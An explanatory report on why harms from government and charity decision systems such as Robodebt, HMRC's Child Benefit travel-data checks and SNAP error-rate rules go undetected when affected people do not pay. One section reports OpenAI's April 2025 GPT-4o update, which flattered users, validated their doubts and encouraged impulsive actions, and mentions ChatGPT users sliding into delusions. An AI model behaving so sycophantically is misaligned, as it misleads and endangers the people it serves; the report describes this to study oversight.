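# Detecting misbehaviour in public-sector and charity AI systems whose users are not paying customers

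## Why is misbehaviour harder to notice when the people affected do not pay?

Governments, aid agencies and charities use automated systems to decide who receives a benefit, whom to investigate, whom to help first and what to advise. The funders of these systems are donors or taxpayers acting through a parliament. The operator is the public body, aid agency or charity that runs the system and acts on its output. The affected person is someone whose benefit, aid, priority or advice depends on the system, whether or not she knows it exists. The funder and the affected person are usually different people, unlike in an ordinary purchase, where the person who pays also sees what she gets. Much of the difficulty of detecting failures follows from this separation.

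Misbehaviour here means output that is unlawful, wrong or systematically unfair, whether the cause is the code, the data, the model or the rule. Three kinds of system produce it. Data matching compares records from two sources by fixed rules and acts on the differences. For example, a benefits office compares the income a claimant reported with the income on file at the tax office and demands repayment where the two differ, which is roughly how Australia's Robodebt scheme worked. A risk score is a number from a statistical model that ranks people by predicted fraud, error or need. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine-learning model of this sort to look for fraud in requests for advances of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. Language-model tools generate text, such as a housing charity chatbot's answer to a tenant about how much notice a landlord must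 give. Many of the best-documented failures involve no machine learning. Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, which suspends jobseekers' payments, runs on fixed rules. But someone who opens a wrong letter can rarely tell which kind of system produced it.

### Exit, voice and alarms

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to an organisation that is getting worse. People can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. Exit works even when people don't explain why they left, because a fall in a shop's takings gives the owner a reason to find out. The option to leave also strengthens voice, because a complaint from someone who could go elsewhere carries a threat.

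A person on unemployment benefit has no second benefits office to try. If she gives up, she loses the money, and the operator sees a closed claim. Members of Nigeria's health insurance scheme for federal civil servants likewise cannot leave it or switch from the organisation that manages their cover. *Do beneficiaries’ views matter in healthcare purchasing decisions?* reports their view that this made the managers indifferent. "If we had the chance to change," one member told the researchers, the managers "would try to find out what we need."

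That leaves voice, which a well-known political science paper, *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984), argues can be enough. The paper compares two ways for the US Congress to supervise government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress looks for problems by examining a sample of what agencies do. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up procedures for citizens and interest groups to report problems, and responds when they do. The paper argues that a legislature that rarely patrols may still be in control, because alarms take less of its time and effort and the prospect of one deters agencies from straying.

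The alarm takes Congress little effort because other people do the noticing and reporting. Congress also has to believe their reports, and Bawn (1994) pointed out in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions* that these are not automatically credible, because the people who make them by definition have something at stake. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, compare an agency's clients to students, who will protest a surprisingly low grade but keep quiet about a surprisingly high one.

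Prendergast (2003), in *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency*, worked out how this one-sided silence affects an agency. In his model an official grants or refuses a benefit on evidence that points the right way with probability *q*. The claimant knows the truth and complains only after a wrongful refusal. A supervisor investigates some cases and penalises the official for any error. Suppose the evidence points to refusal. If the official refuses, she is wrong with probability 1 − *q*, and the resulting complaint leads to an investigation with probability *c*. If she grants the benefit anyway, she is wrong with probability *q*, but nobody complains, and only a routine check, with probability *s*, can expose her. She will refuse honestly only if

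(1 − *q*) × *c* ≤ *q* × *s*.

With *q* at 0.8, the supervisor can investigate complaints at most four times as often as unchallenged grants. If routine checks reach 5% of grants, the supervisor can investigate no more than 20% of complaints. Above that rate, officials start approving doubtful claims to avoid trouble. So a sensible agency ignores some complaints it has every reason to think valid and over-checks grants, which biases oversight against clients.

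Fear of complaints can affect an AI system's decisions only where staff can override the output or managers set the thresholds. Prendergast's model also assumes that claimants know when a decision is wrong and can complain with almost no effort, which is optimistic for someone with a debt notice she cannot understand. However, *Consumers and Agency Problems* (Prendergast, 2002) found that feedback improves decisions when clients and the funder want the same outcome. A tenant and a housing charity both want the chatbot's answer to be right, so a complaint about bad advice should be easier to trust than a complaint about a refused benefit.

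Foreign aid separates the funder from the affected person even further, because they live in different countries. *The institutional economics of foreign aid* (Svensson, 2006), which builds on a 2002 book of the same title by Martens and others, starts from how accountability works at home, where the people who use a service can also vote out whoever runs it badly. In aid, the recipients see the results but have no vote in the donor country, and the taxpayers who do vote there don't see the results. Economists call this a broken feedback loop. Agency staff then attend to what their superiors can observe, which is mostly spending. Svensson reports interviews at Sida, the Swedish aid agency, in which only 2% of respondents said that promotion depended on how their past projects had performed. Many of Sida's country departments paid out as much as 40% of the year's money in the last two months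 of the budget cycle.

News coverage is a poor substitute for the missing feedback loop. Svensson cites an estimate that a food shortage needs 40,000 times as many casualties as an earthquake to have the same chance of reaching American network news, and a system that quietly leaves eligible families off an aid list is more like the food shortage. Martens and colleagues proposed building evaluation into every programme to replace the loop. Svensson agreed that this was needed but warned that agencies usually evaluate themselves and may prefer a weak study, from which nobody can draw a firm conclusion, to a strong one.

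### A wrongful refusal looks like a saving

The operator's accounts mostly reveal inclusion errors, in which a person receives help they should not, because these errors cost money. Exclusion errors, which leave out a person who should receive help, reduce spending. If an office wrongly refuses someone £100 a week, it spends £5,200 less over the year, and its accounts show no debt to that person.

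Britain measures both overpayments and underpayments of benefits, but unevenly. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) put overpayments from fraud and error in 2024-25 at £9.5 billion, or 3.3% of benefit spending, and underpayments from its own mistakes at £1.2 billion, or 0.4%. The same publication used to include underpayments caused by errors in what claimants had told the department, but since the 2023-24 figures DWP has published these separately as "unfulfilled eligibility". The public auditor also removed this category from its formal reservation about the department's accounts (National Audit Office, *DWP Report on Accounts 2024-25*, 2025). Three of the four categories that remain in the main figures concern overpayment (National Audit Office, *DWP Report on Accounts 2025-26*, 2026). The 2025-26 estimates were £9.9 billion in overpayments and £1.2 billion in underpayments, and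 GB News headlined its report *DWP crisis as nearly £10BILLION lost to benefit payment fraud and errors* (O'Donnell, 2026).

Overpayments are the larger sum here, so it is reasonable to focus on them. But the way corrections are recorded can hide wrongful cuts. Beyond the Vote (2026), summarising a report by Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, gives £581 million in "savings" from 1.15 million reviews of Universal Credit claims, about £505 a review. A review that wrongly cut an award would add to a total like that until somebody challenged the cut.

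The problem is sharper in SNAP, the American food-aid programme, because states face financial penalties based on a measure that leaves out households they wrongly turned away. To calculate a state's payment error rate, reviewers take a sample of cases in payment and add up what the state paid to ineligible households, what it overpaid and what it underpaid. FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger group, gives the example of a state that issues $10 million in benefits, including $200,000 to ineligible households and $300,000 in overpayments, and underpays other households by $100,000. Its rate is 6%, because underpayments add to the total instead of offsetting it. The payment error rate is the only SNAP performance measure that carries financial penalties, according to CBPP's *SNAP Includes Extensive Payment Accuracy System*. The financial consequences will grow from fiscal year 2028, when states with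 rates above 6%, 8% and 10% must pay 5%, 10% and 15% respectively of the benefits they issue, according to the Better Government Lab's *SNAP PER Cost Share Projection*.

Underpaying people raises a state's error rate slightly more than overpaying them by the same amount, as Corinth (2026) shows in *State Incentives and Caseload Responses to SNAP Cost Sharing*. Take a state that issues $10 million with $1 million of errors, a rate of 10%. An extra $100,000 of overpayment raises the rate to 10.9%, because total benefits rise too. The same sum in underpayment shrinks the total and raises the rate to 11.1%. A state can lower its rate by keeping out households whose cases are prone to error, such as those with irregular earnings. If it turns away a group that would have received $100,000 with $20,000 of errors, its rate falls to 9.9%. Corinth found no link between the strength of a state's incentive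 and the fall in its caseload, though this comparison could miss an effect if all states reacted alike.

A second SNAP measure does cover people who were turned away. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* defines it as the share of denials, terminations and suspensions in which the state's action was inaccurate or procedurally incorrect. The national rate for fiscal year 2024 was 43.81%, compared with a payment error rate of 10.93%. Because the rate also counts correct refusals that involved a faulty procedure, it doesn't show how many of those households should have received food aid. FRAC is therefore mistaken in reading it as a rate of wrongful denial.

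### From harm to correction

If the accounts miss exclusion errors, someone has to report them, and a report changes something only if every step in the detection chain happens. The affected person must notice the harm, blame the system rather than herself or bad luck, and report it. The operator must then record the report as a problem with the system, someone must count it together with similar reports, and someone must act. The numbers below are invented to show how the probabilities of these steps multiply.

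| Step | Share who get through (invented) | People remaining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The system wrongs them | | 10,000 |
| They notice | 60% | 6,000 |
| They blame the system | 30% | 1,800 |
| They report it | 10% | 180 |
| The operator records the report | 50% | 90 |
| Someone counts it with others | 20% | 18 |

None of these shares is absurdly low, but their product is only 0.18%. A manager who sees eighteen similar complaints out of a large caseload could reasonably think the problem minor. She also cannot tell from the eighteen complaints how many people were wronged, because a fault that wronged only 500 people would produce the same number if the shares were 90%, 50%, 20%, 80% and 50%.

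Because the steps multiply, the easiest improvement may come late in the chain. Doubling the share of people who report would bring the count to 36. Counting together every report the operator already holds would bring it to 90, even if nobody else complained. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) gives a real case of weakness late in the chain. The US consumer-finance regulator passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which must respond. Academics who analysed the complaints together found troubling patterns, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that came from such analysis.

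Detection delay is the period from first harm to a halt. It has three parts: from harm to the first warning, from the warning to official recognition, and from recognition to the halt. Each part needs a different remedy. Better complaint channels shorten only the first, and do not help when an operator has already received warnings but disputes them.

### A chatbot update that lasted five days

Misbehaviour in a commercial product can be noticed and reversed within days. On Thursday 24 April 2025 OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users and, more seriously, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.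 The full reversal came about five days after the release began, according to the timeline in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

Payment explains little of that speed. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and many of them used the free version. The usual market signals were also misleading. Users in the trial before launch had seemed to like the update, and OpenAI thinks training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings helped cause the problem. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but the company overruled them because of the user data.

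The users could, however, see that others were affected, and they could go elsewhere. Everyone got the same change within a few days, knew which product had produced the odd reply, and could post it. Dai and colleagues conjecture that likes and reposts on Twitter served as a rough count, showing that many people had the same complaint. OpenAI says only that it watched early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, so it is unclear how much the public outcry influenced OpenAI. Dai and colleagues also draw a suggestive comparison with a slower harm. At around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives who had slid into "spiritual delusions" over weeks of talking to ChatGPT. National magazines covered those accounts, but no comparable public correction followed. The cause was harder to fix, as Dai and colleagues concede, but the stories also arrived one at a time. A wrongly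 refused claimant is closer to this second group, because her letter is private and she has no way of knowing how many others received one.

### What public bodies have that firms lack

Paying customers are not necessarily well protected either. Brian Elbel and Mark Schlesinger studied Americans who had problems with their health plans, some of whom had lost thousands of dollars or been refused essential care. Very few made a formal complaint, and even fewer changed plan, according to Newswise's *Health Plan Problems*. Exit and voice are both weaker in real markets than in Hirschman's scheme.

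Public bodies also answer to institutions that most firms never face. A claimant can ask a court or tribunal to decide whether a refusal was lawful. Voters can remove the minister responsible, and journalists can use information laws to demand internal documents. Auditors publish their findings even if the operator objects. Britain's public auditor has qualified the accounts of the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) for 37 consecutive years because of fraud and error. DWP itself publishes a fairness assessment of its Universal Credit advances model. In the United States, according to public USDA Food and Nutrition Service figures, Georgia mishandled 82.30% of SNAP denials, terminations and suspensions in fiscal year 2024.

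These protections depend on somebody using them, and outside scrutiny is patchy. State agencies decide who gets SNAP in the United States, and Seifter (2018) found that they are generally less transparent than federal agencies, with fewer watchdog groups following them and a shrinking state press.

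## Do people complain when a system wrongs them?

Many do, but the operator may not count it as a complaint. In the autumn of 2025, Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), stopped Child Benefit for nearly 24,000 families because travel records suggested they had left the country. About 14,400 of them were entitled to the money. Parents made thousands of phone calls, but HMRC recorded few complaints.

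HMRC pays Child Benefit to around 6.9 million families. A parent who claims for a newborn may have no further contact with HMRC until the child turns 16, so someone who emigrates can keep receiving the money for years. To find such people, HMRC gave claimants' details to the Home Office, the interior ministry, which compared them with airline passenger records and returned the names of those who appeared to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. HMRC staff made each decision to suspend a payment.

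### From pilot to rollout

HMRC first tried the method in 2024 on a random sample of 200,000 claimants, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). The Home Office returned 4,262 matches. Experienced staff checked these people against the payroll records employers send to HMRC and dropped 527 who still seemed to have a job in Britain. Other checks, such as whether the claimant had died, removed 79 more. HMRC immediately stopped payments to the remaining 3,656 and asked them to prove they lived in the UK.

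HMRC found that 61% of the people flagged in the pilot were ineligible, compared with 50% in its other Child Benefit checks, and judged the pilot a success. The other 1,411 people had lost payments they were entitled to. These were wrongful flags, meaning cases where a system marks eligible or honest people as ineligible or suspect. HMRC's performance measures covered suspected fraud, confirmed fraud and losses prevented, but not the harm to these people.

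HMRC then made the process harsher. At a workshop in May 2025, staff removed the payroll check from the start of the process. Reading payroll records takes judgement, and HMRC was using temporary staff because the experienced staff it had planned to use were not yet available. At the same workshop, staff lengthened the form for people who had travelled to the European Economic Area to 14 pages and 73 questions.

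The third change was unplanned. The Home Office searched five years of travel, instead of the previous 12 months as in the pilot. HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun, because the share of claimants who matched had stayed about the same. The longer period made some absurd enquiries more likely, such as one about a trip that a parent took before the child was born.

HMRC opened a few hundred enquiries a week from August 2025 and over 5,000 a week by late October, for a total of 23,794.

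People in Northern Ireland were especially likely to look as if they had emigrated. Suppose a family flies from Belfast to Spain, and the Home Office receives the airline's record of their departure. They then fly back to Dublin, in the Republic of Ireland, and drive home across the land border. The Home Office has no data from Dublin airport, so its records show no return. HMRC opened enquiries into 826 people in Northern Ireland and found that 744 of them (90%) were eligible, as its chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), told Parliament's Treasury Committee.

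The pilot probably covered only about 140 cases in Northern Ireland, and a senior HMRC official suggested to MPs that this may have been too few to reveal the problem (Dunton, 2026, *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*). That seems doubtful, because if nine in ten of those people were also eligible, a simple comparison with the rest of the country would have shown this. But the payroll check may have removed some of them before HMRC stopped their payments.

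### 22,500 calls and 51 payments

The story became public in late October. The Detail's *'Deeply troubling'* recounts how the Belfast news site first found Northern Irish families who had lost their payments after coming home through Dublin. Working with the Guardian, it then found hundreds of cases in the rest of the UK. Airlines send passenger details before departure, so the Home Office's data include people who never boarded. One woman was recorded as having emigrated to Norway, although she never went because the wedding she had planned to attend there was cancelled. A family had turned back at the departure gate because a child had an epileptic seizure.

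Parliament took up the case within weeks. The Treasury Committee's chair called HMRC "cavalier" (Dunton, 2025, *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown*). Ministers released new figures in reply to an opposition MP's written question. The National Audit Office then investigated and published its findings in June 2026.

Before the press reports, HMRC had its own warning from the calls it received about the enquiries. It handled 132 in the week of 15 September and 2,156 in the week of 13 October, which is roughly when it realised it had to act. It had expected more calls as it opened more enquiries, so calls as a percentage of active enquiries are a fairer measure. That percentage rose from 4% to 13% over the same weeks, but it had already reached 10% in August, when numbers were small. HMRC did not stop immediately, and opened 9,839 enquiries, about four in ten of the total,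 in the fortnight from 13 October.

By February 2026 HMRC had handled over 22,500 calls, though some parents must have rung more than once. HMRC told the National Audit Office that complaints about its Child Benefit checks as a whole had remained low. By April it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, or about £63 each.

These figures are weak evidence that few people suffered. A parent who rings up and gets her money back has little reason to make a formal complaint. HMRC offered compensation only to those who could show financial loss or distress, and most compensation starts with a complaint, so the small payments add little evidence beyond the low complaint count. An operator that watched only complaints would have missed this case, although complaints can rise sharply in similar cases, as they did with Australia's Robodebt.

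The detection delay was about three months from the first enquiries of the rollout to the halt. This was quick, partly because the scheme stopped payments at once, hit thousands of families within weeks of each other, and sent letters mentioning a trip that parents could check against their own memory. The delay was as long as 19 months if counted from the start of the pilot, when HMRC was already suspending payments to smaller numbers of eligible people.

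### Why the published error rates differ

The published counts of eligible families range from under 13,000 to over 17,000, all for the same group of enquiries.

| Date of count | Source | Eligible | Ineligible | Open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 November 2025 | The Detail | 14,994 | 1,019 | 7,781 |
| 31 December 2025, first version | Dunton | 17,048 | 1,109 | 5,600 |
| December 2025, corrected | Marks | 12,800 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
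| April 2026 | National Audit Office | 14,156 | 9,010 | 628 |
| 27 July 2026 | Marks | 14,400 | 9,300 | 100 |

The count of over 17,000, which HMRC gave as 71%, was wrong because it included cases that HMRC had screened but never opened, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026).

The ineligible share looked tiny at first because eligible parents wanted their money back and replied quickly, while HMRC took until January and February to close most of the other cases. In the corrected figures, ineligible people made up 8% of closed cases in December and 41% in February.

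The remaining difference between the National Audit Office's figures and HMRC's own for April arises because they classified some cases differently. The National Audit Office found 59% of people eligible, 38% ineligible and 3% undecided. Its 59% combines 8,829 people whom HMRC confirmed as eligible with 5,327 whom it cleared through a late payroll check. HMRC counted about 9,500 people as ineligible that month, roughly 500 more than the auditor did. This gap matches the 507 people whom HMRC had first found ineligible but whose cases it had reopened, and whom the auditor counted as undecided. HMRC's July figures of 61% eligible and 39% ineligible are the best available.

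Even the 39% may be too high, because HMRC ends payments to people who don't reply. Dunton reports that at the end of 2025 HMRC deemed people who had not answered its letters and calls to have left the country. Many of them probably had, but neither HMRC's figures nor the auditor's separate people with evidence against them from people who only failed to reply.

Tina Pearson, a single parent in Yorkshire, might easily never have complained when HMRC stopped her child benefit. She told The Detail that HMRC had written to say she had moved to Spain. She had no passport and had never been there, so she took the letter for a scam and ignored it. She rang only when she noticed that the money had stopped, and HMRC restored it a week later. In the pilot, about 14% of the people HMRC found ineligible later won on appeal, according to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child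 benefits to resume*.

HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026 with a cap of 50 new enquiries a week, which it raised to 100 in April. It restored the payroll check, added ferry and Channel Tunnel records, and excluded Northern Irish claimants who had travelled to Ireland. Parents now have a month to reply before HMRC suspends anything. In his letter of 2 September, Marks said that the cautious phase was over. HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries by 27 July, about twice what a cap of 100 a week would have allowed. Almost half of the about 650 closed cases were ineligible, though the first rollout's figures changed a great deal as more cases closed. HMRC now expects to save less than the £350 million it had forecast, and proposes, among other things, to search a longer period of travel to make up the difference. It promises that this time it will not open enquiries about absences before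 the Child Benefit award.

### Who reports a problem

A neighbourhood may produce few reports because it has few problems or because its residents don't report them. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, found a way to distinguish these causes for New York's 311 service, through which residents report problems such as potholes and fallen trees. They used 223,416 requests about street trees from 2017 to 2020.

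Their method relies on duplicates. The first report proves that a problem exists, and any further reports before the city inspects it reveal how readily people there report. If residents report independently and at a steady rate, the estimated rate is

reports after the first ÷ total days of observation,

and the average wait before a first report is one divided by that rate. To take invented numbers, suppose the city observes 100 fallen branches for ten days each and receives 50 further reports. The rate is 50 ÷ 1,000, or 0.05 a day, so a branch lies there for 20 days on average before anyone reports it.

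Liu and colleagues estimated that a typical hazardous tree waits 2.2 days for a first report in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For illegal damage to a tree, the waits are 15.9 and 30.7 days respectively. These comparisons hold the tree's condition and risk rating constant. Areas with higher incomes, more graduates and more white residents reported faster, and this pattern remained after accounting for population density.

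The method needs several people who can each come across the same problem. It does not easily handle private problems, such as Liu and colleagues' example of bed bugs in a flat. A wrong benefit decision is private in this sense, since usually only one household can report it.

For private harms, researchers need to know who the victims were. *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* (Raval, 2018) uses company customer records, obtained by investigators in nine fraud cases, to identify the victims. Raval, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency, compared the victims' postal areas with those of people who had complained to public agencies and consumer bodies.

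Very few victims complained. In the five cases with average losses of about $30 to $110, there were between 0.35 and 7.3 complaints for every 1,000 victims. Where people lost about $500 or more, there were between 28 and 144. So even in the case with the most complaints, which cost victims about $2,800 each, at least 85% did not complain to any of these bodies. More may have complained to the company itself, where fraud victims most often complain, according to a survey that Public Citizen quotes.

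Complaints per victim were also lower in areas with more Black or Hispanic residents. Raval estimated that, with income, education and other characteristics held constant, an area where everyone is Black would have 61% fewer complaints per victim than an area with no Black residents. The equivalent figure for Hispanic residents is 43%. The differences were statistically significant in six of the nine cases for Black residents and five for Hispanic residents. He could observe only the make-up of each area, not the race of each victim.

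### Why people stay silent

People cannot complain about a system they do not know exists. HMRC's letters at least mentioned travel, but a claimant whom a risk score flags for investigation may get no such clue. Advisers may know little more than claimants do. HMRC told The Detail that it had held one online meeting with advice groups, in January 2025, and kept no minutes. In October one adviser had to ask whether HMRC was checking flight records.

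Others know that something is wrong but blame the wrong cause. Pearson first suspected a scam and later identity theft. HMRC had to issue a statement, which Revenuebenefits reproduced, that the letters "are not a scam". A claimant who has filled in a long form may just as easily assume she made a mistake on it.

Fear also stops people from complaining. Someone who disputes a partial disability award risks losing money, because a reconsideration can lower the award as well as raise it. Migrants may worry that any contact with the state will draw attention to their immigration status, a possibility the FTC has raised about fraud victims.

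Complaining also takes work. In the first rollout, HMRC asked for bank statements, travel tickets, a letter from the child's school and a doctor's letter or medical records, all within a month. An adviser told HMRC that its letters can take weeks to arrive. The payroll check spares many employees this work, but it cannot help people who are self-employed or have no job.

Raval tested some of these explanations. Not knowing about the fraud or where to report it did not seem to explain why people in minority areas complained less, because the gap did not shrink when victims had lost thousands of dollars and had every reason to find out. Language did not seem to be the cause either, since the gap for Hispanic areas was smaller where more residents were born abroad or spoke a language other than English. He also found little support for distrust of government in particular, because complaints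 to the Better Business Bureaus, which are private, showed a similar pattern. He thinks a more general lack of trust, or a feeling of exclusion from society, is more likely. He studied American consumers, not benefit claimants, but the results suggest that translated forms and better publicity would not close the whole gap.

### What appeals can show

An appeal takes more effort than a phone call, but it ends in an independent ruling. Britain publishes detailed figures for Personal Independence Payment (PIP), which helps with the extra costs of disability. Officials decide these claims after an assessment, so the figures are evidence about how people use appeals, not about how an algorithm performs.

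Between 2021 and 2025, officials made 3.6 million initial decisions after an assessment and awarded PIP in 54% of them, according to DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026). Claimants must ask the department to reconsider a decision before they can appeal, and they did so for 20% of the decisions. The department changed the award in 16% of the reconsiderations it completed. Claimants appealed against 7% of the initial decisions. The department conceded 19% of these appeals before the hearing, and claimants won 65% of the cases that tribunals decided at a hearing.

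The 20% and 7% are shares of all decisions, including generous ones that nobody would dispute. About 1.66 million of the decisions were refusals. Even if every challenge had come from someone who was refused, only 43% of those people would have asked for a reconsideration and about 15% would have appealed. The real shares are lower because some challengers had received an award and wanted a larger one.

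A success rate of 65% shows that the department turns down or underpays many people with good claims, and that its own reconsiderations fail to correct these decisions. A tribunal can hear evidence that the official never saw, so a win doesn't always mean that the official was careless.

The success rate of appeals shows very little about the people who never appealed. Suppose that officials refuse 1,000 people, 150 of them take their cases to a hearing, and 65%, or about 98, win. Officials wrongly refused just under 10% of the 1,000 if they were right about all of the other 850, and about 95% if they were wrong about all of them. The success rate cannot narrow that range. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would put the true figure well below 65%, but some people with strong cases are too ill or too frightened to appeal, or have nobody to help them. A rising success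 rate is also ambiguous, because it could mean that decisions have got worse or that the process has become so tiring that only people with the strongest cases persist.

An operator can learn more about people who do not complain by checking cases itself. When HMRC brought back the payroll check in late October 2025, it applied the check to every open enquiry, whether or not the parent had been in touch. By mid-November it had restored 5,327 payments automatically.

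## What happens to the warnings that do arrive?

HMRC halted its Child Benefit suspensions about three months after the rollout began. Two other governments received clear warnings about their benefit systems and carried on for years. Australian officials had legal advice against the method behind Robodebt in 2014, before the scheme had produced any debts, but the government did not abandon it until November 2019. In the Netherlands, an internal legal memo and an ombudsman's report in 2017 criticised how the tax authority treated parents on childcare benefit, but the authority's harshest rule stayed in force until late 2019.

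### How income averaging creates a debt

Robodebt, a data-matching scheme, checked Australian benefit claimants' reported earnings against tax records. The law bases each fortnight's benefit on that fortnight's income, so claimants reported every two weeks to the Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through its agency Centrelink. The tax office figure covered a whole year. The system divided it by 26 and assumed that the person had earned the same amount in every fortnight.

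Take someone who earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. She truthfully reports that she is earning nothing.

| | First 13 fortnights (working) | Last 13 fortnights (on benefit) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real earnings per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |

The system now attributes A$1,000 of undeclared income to each fortnight on benefit. Suppose a simple rule cuts the benefit by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight. Each payment then looks A$450 too high, and over 13 fortnights she appears to owe A$5,850 when she owes nothing.

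The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) reports that the department then asked the claimant to prove she had reported her income correctly, and demanded the money if she could not. Some reviews went back to 2010-11, so she might need five-year-old payslips. This reversed the burden of proof. Joel Townsend, a lawyer, explains in LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* that before claiming money back, Centrelink should have satisfied itself that she had improperly received the benefit in that particular fortnight, which a yearly average cannot show.

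Averaging works for someone on a steady wage. Officials had used it before Robodebt, but seldom, and usually with the claimant's agreement and other evidence that their income was regular. Not every Robodebt debt depended on averaging, which contributed to between 52% and 66% of debts in the three financial years from 2017-18, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*. The summary condenses the findings of the Royal Commission, a public inquiry into the scheme held in 2022 and 2023.

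### Advice before the launch

Human Services ran the scheme, but another department, Social Services, was responsible for benefits law. When the two discussed the idea in October 2014, Social Services disliked it. One of its lawyers advised that a debt calculated by averaging "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". Human Services also had its own warning. In a 2014 analysis, just over 95% of the debts it calculated by averaging differed from those its staff worked out by hand. Some differences may have been small, but the method was clearly unreliable.

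In January 2015 Social Services repeated that the plan would need a change in the law. Human Services responded by removing the words "averaging" and "smoothing" from its draft briefing. On 20 February Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, signed a version that still indicated a need for new legislation, though the reason was hard to find. The proposal that went to a cabinet committee on 25 March left out the legal problem and promised "no change to how income is assessed". The committee approved the proposal, under which the department expected to carry out 866,857 checks and save about A$1 billion.

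A pilot in May and June 2015 gave another warning. Human Services wrote to 2,600 people and about 60% did not respond, far more than it had assumed. Under the scheme's rules, not responding led to averaging, so a low response rate meant many more unreliable debts. Officials drafted a briefing on the results for the head of the department but never sent it to her. The scheme started on 1 July 2015 with staff doing the checks, and an online version followed a year later.

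Staff noticed too. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, saw that the process did not collect the information needed to calculate a debt properly. In early 2016 she told her supervisor, an internal help desk and two layers of management. A year later she wrote directly to the head of the department. The Royal Commission found that the head did not engage with her concerns.

### Complaints, and an investigation that helped the scheme

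Public complaints surged so much in December 2016 and January 2017 that the department's complaints system struggled to cope. An operator tracking the number of complaints would have detected the problem.

About 80% of the letters the department sent between July and December 2016 had ended in a debt. Critics called the other 20% an error rate, which officials denied. Neither figure measured errors, because the 80% included every false debt that a claimant had failed to disprove. Under the revised version of the scheme that began in February 2017, about 48% of people who received a first letter had no debt.

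Ministers and officials responded to some of the criticism. Alan Tudge, the human services minister, made the system easier to use and added a manual step for staff before it averaged anyone's income. The department also suspended averaging in some unfinished reviews until August 2017. The Australian Council of Social Service, an umbrella group for welfare charities, had objected to averaging itself and to the reversed burden of proof. According to the Attorney-General's Department, the Royal Commission found that Tudge dealt with the group's practical complaints but did nothing about those two objections.

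Complaining also became riskier, because Tudge's side used information about individual claimants in the media to counter criticism. The Royal Commission called this an abuse of power. By July 2017 Tudge knew that at least two people had died by suicide and that their families had named the scheme as a factor. Officials reviewed cases one at a time, and nobody ordered a review of the whole scheme.

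The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints against federal bodies, opened an inquiry in January 2017. The inquiry should have been the best chance to stop the scheme, since he could ask for the legal advice. Social Services officials met his staff on 16 January and did not mention the 2014 advice. They then asked one of the people who had written it for new advice, and she defended averaging as a last resort. The Royal Commission found that an official had pressed her and that the new advice was wrong. When the Ombudsman's office asked for the department's legal advice in February, Social Services at first held back the 2014 document. It handed over both documents on 1 March and falsely claimed that Human Services had changed the plan to meet the earlier objections.

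The Ombudsman's report came out in April 2017. An appendix included a letter in which the head of Social Services stated, without having checked, that the scheme complied with the law. *Robodebt* (Clarke, Michael and Abbas, 2023) credits the report with correcting some of the scheme's many smaller faults and publishing some information that the government had withheld. But the report never examined the policy behind the scheme, and both departments cited it for years as proof that the scheme was sound. In 2018, officials told a new minister that the Ombudsman had endorsed the system's ability to calculate debts accurately. In 2026, even the National Anti-Corruption Commission summarised the report as having determined that the scheme was operating consistently with legislation.

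In 2019, the Ombudsman's draft follow-up report had a section on legality. The new head of Human Services told him that the legal position was "not uncertain" and that his comments might influence a court case. He removed the section on 13 March. Two weeks later, government lawyers gave her department draft advice that the claimant in that case had good prospects of winning, and she did not correct what she had told the Ombudsman.

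### Hundreds of rulings that changed one debt each

Terry Carney, a law professor, was a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard appeals against benefit decisions. On 8 March 2017 he ruled that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. He ruled the same way four more times that year.

A ruling by this tribunal replaced the official's decision in one case but did not oblige the department to treat anyone else differently. The department could accept the result and send the same kind of letter to the next claimant. To settle the question for everybody, somebody had to take it to a court. A claimant who had won had no reason to appeal, and the department did not appeal either. Hearings at the tribunal's first level were private and its decisions unpublished. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains that an appeal to the second level would have made the case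 public. By accepting defeat each time, the department kept the legal argument and the number of defeats from the public.

Claimants who lost could appeal too, and they needed no permission. But they would have had to think of the legal argument themselves, because the decisions in which it had succeeded were private.

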